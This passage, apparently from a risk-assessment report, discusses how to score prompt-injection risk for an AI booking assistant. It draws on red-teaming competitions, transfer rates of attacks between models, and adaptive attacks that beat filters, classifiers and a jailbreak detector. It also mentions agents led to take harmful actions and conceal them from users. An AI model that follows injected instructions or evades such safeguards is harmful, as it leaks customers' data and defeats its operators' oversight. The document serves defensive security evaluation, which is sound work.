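Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) also avoids a probability, but without assuming that attacks succeed. It's a decision tree that turns a few facts about a vulnerability into an action. In the version published by CISA (2022), the first fact is the state of exploitation:

- **None:** there is no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration.
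- **Public proof of concept:** a demonstration is public, or the method of attack is well known.
- **Active:** there is reliable evidence that real attackers have used the exploit.

The scorer then decides whether attackers could automate the attack, whether it would give them partial or total control of the system or access to its information, and how much it would affect essential work and public well-being. These answers lead to one of four results. "Track" and "Track*" both mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means repairing it sooner, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible.

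The booking assistant has no CVE number, but the company can still answer the questions. Prompt injection is a well-known method, so the state is "public proof of concept" even if nobody has attacked this assistant. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* says that a company that detects attempts should choose "active". Attackers can probably automate the emails. The impact is total because the assistant can reach every customer record. The assistant supports the business but isn't essential to it, and a leak of contact details is unlikely to injure or bankrupt people, so the combined effect is medium.

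Two other trees use slightly different questions. The tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* includes a question about how exposed the system is, and an assistant that reads public email counts as "open". CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* describes the newest tree, which is for a directive that CISA (2026) issued to US federal agencies in June. This tree replaces the question about the state of exploitation with a simpler one, whether the flaw is on the KEV list. The last row of the table assumes that CISA could add the assistant's weakness to that list.

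| State of exploitation | CISA's 2022 tree | CERT/CC's tree | CISA's 2026 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Scheduled maintenance | 3 days |
| Public proof of concept | Track* | Scheduled maintenance | 3 days |
| Active | Act | Next opportunity, with overtime if needed | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |

A demonstrated exploit changes the timetable little or not at all in all three trees, while a real attack changes it a lot in the first two. That fits the record for ordinary software, where most vulnerabilities with public exploit code had no observed attacks. But the trees assign the problem different levels of urgency because their designers set different priorities. Under the 2026 tree, an exposed flaw is urgent even without evidence of an attack if attackers can automate its exploitation and gain total control.

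The answers are also open to dispute. If the company called the impact partial, the middle row would become Track, scheduled maintenance and 14 days. CISA's 2022 guide has no "unknown" option, so the scorer has to choose the most reasonable assumption.

Mitigations have little effect on the priority in either tree. CISA tells organisations to record them but doesn't let them change the priority. In CERT/CC's tree, a mitigation that reliably interrupts the attack can change the exposure from "open" to "controlled". This doesn't change the result in any row for the booking assistant, though it would delay the repair if a public exploit threatened more serious harm to people. The trees are also designed for repairs that can be installed, whereas the company has to redesign its assistant. If no repair exists, CERT/CC advises adding controls, shutting the service down or accepting the risk.

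### Equal damage and the price of a filter

Suppose the booking company runs a second assistant with the same tools and the same database. Skilled testers tried for weeks to hijack one assistant and failed, and nobody has tested the other. If the company assumes that attackers will hijack both, it has no reason to work on the untested one first. SSVC would also probably return the same action for both.

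Assuming that an attack will succeed doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy another defence either. If a leak would cost €200,000 and a better filter costs €10,000 a year, the filter has to lower the yearly chance of a leak by more than five percentage points to pay for itself. Someone who took the assumption literally would put that reduction at zero and never buy a filter. David C and Meta both recommend several layers of defence, so they must believe that some layers lower the chance of success, though they don't estimate by how much.

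"Sooner or later" also doesn't specify a time period. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that a modestly skilled attacker would try within a year. If every such attacker succeeded and the years were independent, the chance of a leak would be 30% in one year and 97% in ten. A company deciding what to fix this quarter needs to know which figure applies.

David C replies to such objections that some risk will always remain, and that a system that can't tolerate it may not be a good use for a language model. On this view, the company has to decide whether it could accept the worst outcome, so it needs to estimate the damage but not the probability. If two systems could cause equal damage, it could start with the one that is cheaper to restrict. A defender of this approach could add that a precise success rate does harm if managers leave dangerous permissions in place because of it.

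Limits on an agent also help when nobody attacks it. OpenAI advises companies that permission controls must still work when agents are mistaken or misaligned. Van hamme and colleagues give the example of an agent that responds to a routine request with a faulty database command and corrupts booking records.

This reply is convincing for restrictions with few drawbacks. Limiting each lookup to the sender's own bookings is a small burden on the company and helps whether the chance of an attack is 2% or 60%. The reply is less convincing when a restriction removes the benefit of the system. To choose between answering within a minute and having staff approve every email, the company has to know roughly how much risk the approval would remove.

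Du and colleagues' *RATION* combines fixed rules with limits based on measured behaviour. For example, if an agent makes more tool calls than in 95% of similar harmless tasks, the software pauses it and prompts it to reconsider. On DTap, 16.5% of attacks succeeded against this system, compared with 28.4% against CaMeL, and the system completed more tasks than CaMeL did. But these limits measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is, not the chance of a leak.

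The company still has to estimate how likely a restriction is to fail. In the earlier example, the yearly likelihood of a leak was 12%. Assuming that the assistant has the weakness and that every attacker exploits it raises this to 30%. If the company then restricts the lookups, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting around the restriction, the likelihood falls to 1.5%. The 5% is still a guess, but it is easier to judge than how a language model will respond to future emails from attackers, because the company's programmers can inspect the database rule that enforces the restriction.

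## Whether an exploit against one system predicts success against another

Most evidence about how a language model will respond to an attacker's emails comes from attacks on other systems, and people disagree about how much those attacks prove. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attackers who break the most robust model will "likely crack everything". At the other extreme, the Exploit Maturity metric in CVSS counts only exploits of the vulnerability being scored. Someone who treated every published exploit as near-proof would conclude from Zenity's emails that the booking assistant will leak, while a strict reader of CVSS might conclude nothing from them.

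Researchers can test this by taking attacks that worked on one model and trying them on other models. The share that also succeed is the transfer rate.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or shopping systems, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent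 take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Real attackers would have a harder time than the participants in most respects. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action to trigger. A criminal who writes to the booking company sees only the replies to his own emails. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

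The rule about hiding the attack, however, had the opposite effect. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts but concealed it in only about a quarter of those. An attack on the booking assistant would not need to be concealed, because the attacker is the person who reads its reply.

### Re-running 2,679 successful attacks

After the competition, the researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once against the 13 models and two others, leaving out the screenshot scenarios for models that can't read images. The table shows how the results depended on which model an attack had originally broken.

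| Model originally broken | Attacks re-run | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | (source model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, describes the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weaker model. One template, which presented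 the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

The range of 44% to 81% is uncertain because it comes from only 44 attacks. With so few, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The attacks may not be independent, since a single participant could contribute many versions of one idea. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next, so some of the 44 may have started as attacks on weaker models and would be expected to succeed on them. The zero for Qwen3 VL is more reliable, because at least one of the 276 attacks would probably have worked if the true rate were much above 1%.

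Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken. At least half of the attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model, similar to the rate for several weaker models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and fail the next time. The test itself also varied, because language models simulated some of the tools and judged most of the replies.

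Selection makes the drop larger, because an attack enters the collection only if it worked for the participant. An attack that works one time in five can enter after a lucky success, and it will then fail in about four out of five re-runs. The right baseline for a transfer rate is therefore the re-run rate on the source model rather than 100%. If a set of attacks works again on its source only 60% of the time, a transfer rate of 44% means that switching models reduced the success rate by about a quarter.

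The experiment is also limited because the researchers re-ran only successful attacks. To judge how much a success on one model should raise the estimate for another, a scorer also needs to know how often attacks that failed on the first model work on the second. If a model is vulnerable to almost any attack, it will also be vulnerable to attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, and the high transfer rate will mostly reflect that model's general vulnerability.

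### A rule of thumb from TRAP

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, avoided this problem by running the same 630 attacks against six models. The agents worked on copies of popular websites, including Gmail, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked on a planted button or link. Success rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

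The following counts for those two models come from the published totals and transfer rates.

| | Worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Failed on DeepSeek-R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on GPT-5 | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Failed on GPT-5 | 202 | 348 | 550 |
| Total | 273 | 357 | 630 |

Part of the asymmetry comes from dividing by different totals. The 71 attacks that broke both models are 89% of the 80 that broke GPT-5 but 26% of the 273 that broke DeepSeek-R1. In a test like this, two models with different success rates will always have unequal transfer rates, as long as some attacks work on both.

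An attack's success on GPT-5 is stronger evidence that it will work on DeepSeek-R1 than the reverse. Of the attacks that work on DeepSeek-R1, 26% also work on GPT-5 (71 of 273), compared with 2.5% of those that fail on DeepSeek-R1 (9 of 357). A success on GPT-5 therefore multiplies the odds that an attack works on DeepSeek-R1 by a likelihood ratio of about 10. Of the attacks that work on GPT-5, 89% also work on DeepSeek-R1 (71 of 80), but so do 37% of those that fail on GPT-5 (202 of 550), so a success on DeepSeek-R1 multiplies the odds that an attack works on GPT-5 by only about 2.4.

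As a rule of thumb, a successful exploit against a stronger system is better evidence about a weaker system than the reverse, because so many attacks succeed only against weak systems. Failures are more informative when they occur on the weaker system. An attack that failed on DeepSeek-R1 had a 2.5% chance of working on GPT-5, while an attack that failed on GPT-5 still had a 37% chance of working on DeepSeek-R1.

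The ratio of 10 is probably too high for most real comparisons, because only the model changed between these tests. Persuading an agent to click on a link is also easier than getting it to look up and send customer records. A low attack success rate may not mean that a model resists attacks well. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded only 17% of the time, but the model completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't carry them out.

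An older and larger competition, also on Gray Swan's platform, had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models in March and April 2025. Attacks on the more robust models again transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The collected attacks also worked on two models outside the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks on the platform transfer between models. On those figures, a published exploit is useful evidence that another system is vulnerable, but far from proof.

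### Later rounds and newer models

Developers have since released successors to most of these models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026 and has added a contest against agents as companies deploy them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks from the rounds in the first half of 2026, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. Given 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Claude Opus 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Old attacks therefore still work on many current models, but rarely on the most resistant ones.

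The choice of attacks raises these figures above what a typical published exploit would achieve. Anthropic left out models that participants had targeted in the competition, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it than against others.

It can also be hard to say which of two systems is stronger. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, in an earlier version of the same test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The order reversed when Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker it had trained on coding tasks against earlier Claude models. With thinking turned on and the extra safeguards off, the latest version of Shade succeeded in 91% of attempts on Opus 5 and 19% on Sonnet 5.

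Some of that gap may come from a second model inside the system. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to some newer models, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Shade succeeded in 57% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but all of those successes were against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An exploit against Opus 4.8 would therefore be good evidence about the security of a product named after a newer model.

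Size and general ability are also poor guides to how well a model resists an attack. *NameTrap* (2026) tested attacks that use variable names to lead coding agents into writing insecure code. In 68 of 261 pairs of models, an attack worked better on the second model than on the one used to create it. One attack succeeded 20% of the time on a small Qwen model and 100% of the time on a much larger one. This result fits the rule of thumb only if "stronger" means more resistant to the attack in question rather than larger, and the TRAP counts support the rule only in that sense.

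### The wording and the method

Some attacks depend on details of one model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used a program to search for strings of characters that would make Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, obey hidden instructions. Strings tuned to one task worked 61% of the time on that model and 25% of the time on a larger Qwen model. Strings tuned to many tasks worked 48% and 36% of the time. Both kinds worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the simulation template from the Gray Swan competition was in ordinary language and worked on models from several developers.

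An attack method may work on a new system even when the exact text of an earlier attack fails there. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained language models to write prompt injections for one group of coding tasks. Their injections also succeeded on everyday and shopping tasks, including against target models that weren't used in training. On a second benchmark, they broke two models that a fixed attack failed to break. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), a study of attacks on code-writing models, points out that an attacker with only one target doesn't need an attack that transfers, because they can tune the attack to that target.

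People who count only exploits on the same system are often right that the published text won't work on another. But a transfer rate measures what happens when an attacker copies the text unchanged, and editing an email takes very little effort. In a small test on TRAP's copy of Google Calendar, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of each attack's wording to suit the user's task, and the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6%.

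### What makes a system comparable

A scorer who wants a base rate for the booking assistant has to decide which other systems to count. This is the reference-class problem, in which one case belongs to many groups and each group can have a different rate. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against AI agents in general and 4.8% of the time against agents using tools, as the assistant does. The tool-use rate would be 0.6% if the assistant ran on Opus 4.5 and 8.9% if it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

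A narrower group resembles the assistant more closely but contains fewer attacks. The narrowest group contains only the assistant itself, which nobody has tested. There is no formula for choosing the right group, but the experiments show which features can change the result.

| Feature | What to compare | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model, its family and version, and any other model that answers some requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 45% of the re-run attacks and Gemini 3 Pro to 16% (Dziemian and colleagues) |
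| Attacker's access | Where the attacker can place text, and whether the agent will read it there | On three open models, attacks worked 52% of the time in a profile's "About" section and 4% in a random post (Korgul and colleagues) |
| Attacker's view | What the attacker knows about the task, the tools and the agent's responses | Tailoring attacks to the task raised success from 3.3% to 18.6% in the calendar test (Korgul and colleagues) |
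| Tools | Whether the agent can take the same harmful action, and through what interface | Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use (Dziemian and colleagues) |
| Defences | Which filters and permission limits were on | Safeguards cut success against Fable 5.1 in a browser test from 2.6% to zero (Anthropic) |

The features don't matter equally for every exploit, so counting how many rows match would be a mistake. *FRAME* gives close matches a fixed weight when it averages success rates, but the experiments don't support any single set of weights. Model family was almost decisive for the strings that a program had optimised on Qwen, but much less important for the simulation template.

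It makes sense to take each difference between the two systems and ask whether the exploit would still have worked with that difference in place. Tools and permissions should come first because they can settle the question on their own. For example, if the booking company's database returned only the sender's own bookings, an attacker couldn't use it to get anyone else's. The attacker's access and view of the system should come next. Zenity's attackers had already extracted the names of their target's files and tools, so the company would have to ask whether a stranger could learn as much about its assistant by email. After that, it can compare the models and ask which system is more resistant.

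### Two exploits and one email assistant

Suppose the booking assistant runs on a moderately robust commercial model and can still look up any customer. The company guesses that 20% of published attack emails would work on it unchanged, or odds of 1:4. Two new exploits then appear in the same week.

The first is a plain-English email that made another company's support agent send out customer records. That agent had similar tools and ran on a more robust model, and the attackers could see only its replies. Success against a more robust model favours transfer, and most of the features match, so the likelihood ratio could be near the 10 from TRAP. The company might halve it to 5, because the two systems differ in more than their model and the researchers may have reported a lucky success. That would move the odds from 1:4 to 5:4 and the estimate from 20% to about 56%.

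The second exploit is a string of characters that a program found by searching the internals of a small open model. It made a test agent leak a file in 90% of attempts, which is more impressive than a single stolen batch of records. But the small model is weaker than the company's commercial model and belongs to a different family, and the attackers had access to its internals, which nobody has for the commercial model. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the estimate stays near 20%.

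If the assistant ran on a larger model from the same open family, the second exploit would matter much more. Strings from the small Qwen model kept between two-fifths and three-quarters of their success on the larger one. An attacker who knew which model the company used could also download it and run the search again.

The 56% is the chance that a copied email works, so it is too low for an attacker willing to rewrite the email. It also doesn't account for any filter or permission limit that the company's agent has and the other company's agent lacked. The company would have to estimate separately how much that defence lowers the chance.

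## How much a mitigation should lower the score

One way to estimate a mitigation's effect is to attack the system before and after adding it and compare the success rates. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) did this with a chatbot similar to the booking assistant. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8B, a small model with public weights. The researchers collected 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its operator's instructions or produced prohibited content.

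The researchers removed formatting code from retrieved documents and put each email between labels that marked it as an email. The attack success rate then fell from 80% to 15% overall, and from 75% to 10% for instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The researchers lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. The impact rating stayed at 5, so the risk score, which is the product of the two, fell from 20 (Critical) to 10 (Medium).

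The fixes stop most of these prompts, but the new rating of 2 is debatable. The scale defines likelihood by the effort an attack takes. A rating of 1 means the attack needs large resources and has no public tools, and 5 means automated tools make it easy for almost anyone. The scale has no rule for converting a success rate into a rating. Someone who sent all 50 prompts to the repaired chatbot would still expect seven or eight to work, and would need no more skill than before. An analyst who chose 3 for that reason would get a risk score of 15, which is High. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. Their test was also static, because they chose the prompts before making the fixes. An attacker who rewrote the prompts might do much better.

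### Planned and untested mitigations

A planned mitigation can't stop an email that arrives today, so it shouldn't lower the score. If the booking company installs its filter three months into the twelve-month period, the filter can affect only the remaining nine months.

A mitigation that is running but untested may do nothing. Spotlighting, a common defence, puts special symbols around outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models with the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 5.8% to 0.9% on a Qwen model, barely changed on a Nemotron model (11.7% to 11.4%), and rose from 39.5% to 43.9% on a Gemma model. A company that used the Gemma model and relied on the Qwen result would have lowered its score for a defence that didn't help.

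A sound mitigation can also fail because of a mistake in the software around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a paid test of filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons. In one case the filter flagged a harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the participant, who therefore seemed to have beaten the filter. The booking company could make a similar mistake if its filter scanned the body of each email but skipped the attachments.

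An untested filter, prompt or round of safety training is no reason to lower the score. A permission limit, such as restricting each lookup to the sender's own bookings, can lower the score somewhat once a programmer has inspected the rule and tested it with a forbidden lookup.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the case against giving mitigations generous credit for static tests. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These defences add instructions to the prompt, retrain the model, filter text, or plant a secret signal that reveals when an attacker has taken over. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the researchers succeeded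 more than 90% of the time against most of them. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, still failed 71% of the time.

The researchers gave their attackers large budgets. In one automated method, an attacking model got 32 sessions of five tries each for every test case, and learned from the results. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants together beat every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search beat 69%. A company that had used only the automated search would have wrongly concluded that the defences held in the other 31%.

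These rates describe the outcome of a long search, so a rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95 emails in 100 get through. Searches against filters could also use the filter's confidence scores, which a criminal writing to the booking company could not see. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and they say they did not study how hard it was.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. The researchers tested defences of the same four kinds with fixed attacks and with six adaptive ones, and recorded the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The average increase over two models was 15.8 percentage points. But the fixed attacks covered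 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase could come from the choice of cases.

There is no reliable way to convert a static result into an adaptive one. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Spotlighting's failure rate rose from 1% under static attacks to over 95% under adaptive ones, while the average failure rate in the later study roughly doubled. Results for the same defence can also differ widely between studies. MetaSecAlign, a trained defence, failed 96% of the time in the earlier study and at most 50% of the time in the later one, which used a different model and different test cases.

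### Adaptive tests that are too weak

An adaptive test can still be weak. The defence that Dhouib and colleagues developed cut the attack success rate on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% in static tests. They then tried an automated attacker that improves by learning from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence it never received a useful signal. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to static attacks.

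Bayes' rule supports their decision. The search stalled against most of the combinations, so it would probably have stalled whether their defence was strong or weak, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Running the same attack with the defence switched off can check this. If the attack fails then too, its failure against the defended system is not evidence for the defence.

Designers can also misjudge how well they have attacked their own work. The designers of JBShield, a jailbreak detector that monitors a model's internal activity, tested it against attacks modified to evade it and reported a 0% success rate. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better attack that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against the detector and up to 30.7% against the full system. Their attack needed access to the model's internals, so its success is little evidence of how an outsider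 would do against a commercial model, but the original 0% was measured with the same kind of access.

Derya and Sunar built a replacement and also attacked that. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. He et al. report that none of their six adaptive attacks on their own defence succeeded more than 10% of the time. Both results deserve more credit than the results of a static test. But they come from the defences' designers, as JBShield's 0% did, and an outside team's attacks might succeed more often.

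### Constitutional Classifiers under paid attack

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters in which the testers found the 128-token error, have since become one of the best-documented cases of a mitigation under long, adaptive testing. They are models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defend against jailbreaks by users, so they wouldn't stop an email from hijacking the booking assistant, but their history is useful for judging how much a filter can achieve.

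In the first test, participants attacked a prototype of the classifiers, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a version that refused far fewer and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The paid test used the prototype, so a scorer could not simply apply its result to the new version.

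In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that ended then would have looked like a complete success for the defense. In the last two days four participants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

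*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports paid tests of four versions. A flaw counts as "high-risk" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
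| Classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

The designers found that attackers could evade one version by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless without the request, so the next version checked the request and answer together. The number of flaws per attempt then fell by about half.

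The last two rows need more caution. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with a lightweight first check, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production version had the lowest rate of flaws, with one found in 198,000 attempts, but testers would have expected to find only 1.7 at the previous version's rate, so the result is very weak evidence of an improvement.

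### A higher cost for the attacker

These results are good evidence that the classifiers make attacks take more effort. Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a similar example in *State of Jailbreaks*. His team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a known method, but needed more than seven hours to break another model released six months later. He attributes such gains mainly to deliberate work on safeguards rather than to smarter models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

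Getting past a filter can also make the answers an attacker gets less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of disguising requests and answers on a difficult science test. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

But an attack that takes a lot of effort is still possible, and Davies says that his team has broken every model it has tested. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack later beat Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries. The low price is slightly misleading, since the attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also notes that the classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers. They could therefore keep working against such people even though experts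 can beat them.

A mitigation that makes attacks harder to develop lowers the score only until someone shares a working attack that others can copy, unless the company notices and blocks that attack first.

A mitigation may also protect against only one kind of request. On the same model, Davies's team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes to get help with other harmful topics. A mail filter that stops requests for passwords well may be much worse at recognising a polite request for another customer's booking. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections looked like ordinary business instructions, which a filter can't block without also stopping legitimate messages.

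### Attackers who only copy

A defender of static tests can reply that few criminals are as skilled, patient or well funded as these researchers. Someone who wants a small travel company's customer list might try a few published emails and move on. For that attacker, the fall from 80% to 15% in the *STRIDE-AI* test may be a fair estimate, and the 95% that Nasr and colleagues measured would be far too pessimistic. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they recommend filters as a limited defence that can stop "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks".

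The reply justifies some credit, but how much depends on how many attackers only copy. Suppose four in five attackers send published emails unchanged, and the filter cuts the share of them who succeed by 80%. The others rewrite their emails until one gets through, so a static test earns no credit against them. If both groups were equally successful before, the share of successful attacks that remains is

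0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 36%

The booking company's earlier estimate of a 12% yearly likelihood would fall to about 4.3%. Applying the 80% reduction to all attackers would give 2.4%. If half the attackers rewrote their emails, the figure would be 7.2%.

Nobody knows what proportion of attackers rewrite exploits, but AI makes rewriting easy, and the calendar test by Korgul and colleagues suggests that small changes can be enough. The company could reasonably assume that a substantial minority of attackers rewrite them, and revise that assumption if it finds otherwise in its logs.

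### Live use and later changes

Logs from a running system can show what attackers actually send, which no laboratory test can, but they are less useful for counting the attacks a filter misses. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production filter on a month of real traffic and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries. That is a good sign for ordinary users, but a filter that missed every attack could also have a low refusal rate. The booking company would have the same problem if it counted only blocked emails. To find misses, it could check which customer records the assistant retrieved for each message and investigate any that didn't belong to the sender.

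Another way to test a mitigation is to let people attack the live system. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in deployed products, partly to test whether the company's monitoring detects them. This combines adaptive testing with evidence from operation.

Monitoring can itself be a mitigation. The automated attack on the classifiers took about 660,000 queries, and the AI Security Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. A chatbot provider can ban an account that keeps triggering the filter, but a ban does less to stop an attacker who sends emails, because a new address costs almost nothing. The booking company would gain more from an alert that pauses the assistant when the number of blocked emails suddenly rises.

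A good test result may no longer apply after the system changes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a new round of paid attacks on the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4, which began when the model was released in May 2025. How much a change of model matters depends on the defence. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that protected two different Claude models, and argued that the difference in models hardly affected the comparison because the classifiers provided most of the protection. Spotlighting relies on the model to follow its instructions, and its results varied greatly between models. Changing a defence's settings can also make a test result out of date. If the company makes the mail filter less strict because staff complain that it blocks too many genuine customers, the old test no longer describes the filter in use.

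A mitigation can become less effective as attackers learn, even if the mitigation itself doesn't change. The previous generation of Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks before further testing uncovered new ways around it. A test result from last year may therefore justify a smaller reduction in the score than the same result from last week.

### Credit for each testing status

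The table below synthesizes this evidence into rules of thumb, because no study has measured how much credit each status deserves. "Credit" means a reduction in the chance that an attack succeeds. If the model, tools or settings change, a mitigation gets no credit until someone repeats the relevant tests.

| Testing status | Permissible credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | None | Score again once the mitigation is running. |
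| Deployed but untested | None for filters, prompts and safety training; some for a permission limit | Someone has inspected the permission rule and tried forbidden actions on the live system. |
| Tested statically | The measured reduction for attackers who copy known attacks; none for those who rewrite them | The attacks work without the mitigation, and the test uses the same model, tools and settings as the live system. |
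| Tested adaptively, and testers often succeeded | A reduction only for attackers who are unlikely to match the testers' effort | The testers recorded their time, money and access, and no working attack is public. |
| Tested adaptively, and testers rarely or never succeeded | A larger reduction, for attackers with no more skill, time or access than the testers | The same attacks beat the undefended system, and skilled people from outside the design team took part. |
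| Observed in operation | An increase or decrease in the credit from earlier tests; none for a lack of known incidents alone | The company looks for missed attacks as well as blocked ones, and continues to test the live system. |

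## What test results say about the chance of compromise

Suppose the booking company sends 520 malicious emails to a copy of its assistant, and none of them gets a customer record out. The attack success rate is 0%, but the company can't use 0% in its likelihood score, because an assistant that leaks a record in one of every thousand attacks on average would pass the same test 59% of the time.

### The rule of three

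A clean result does set a limit on the success rate. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

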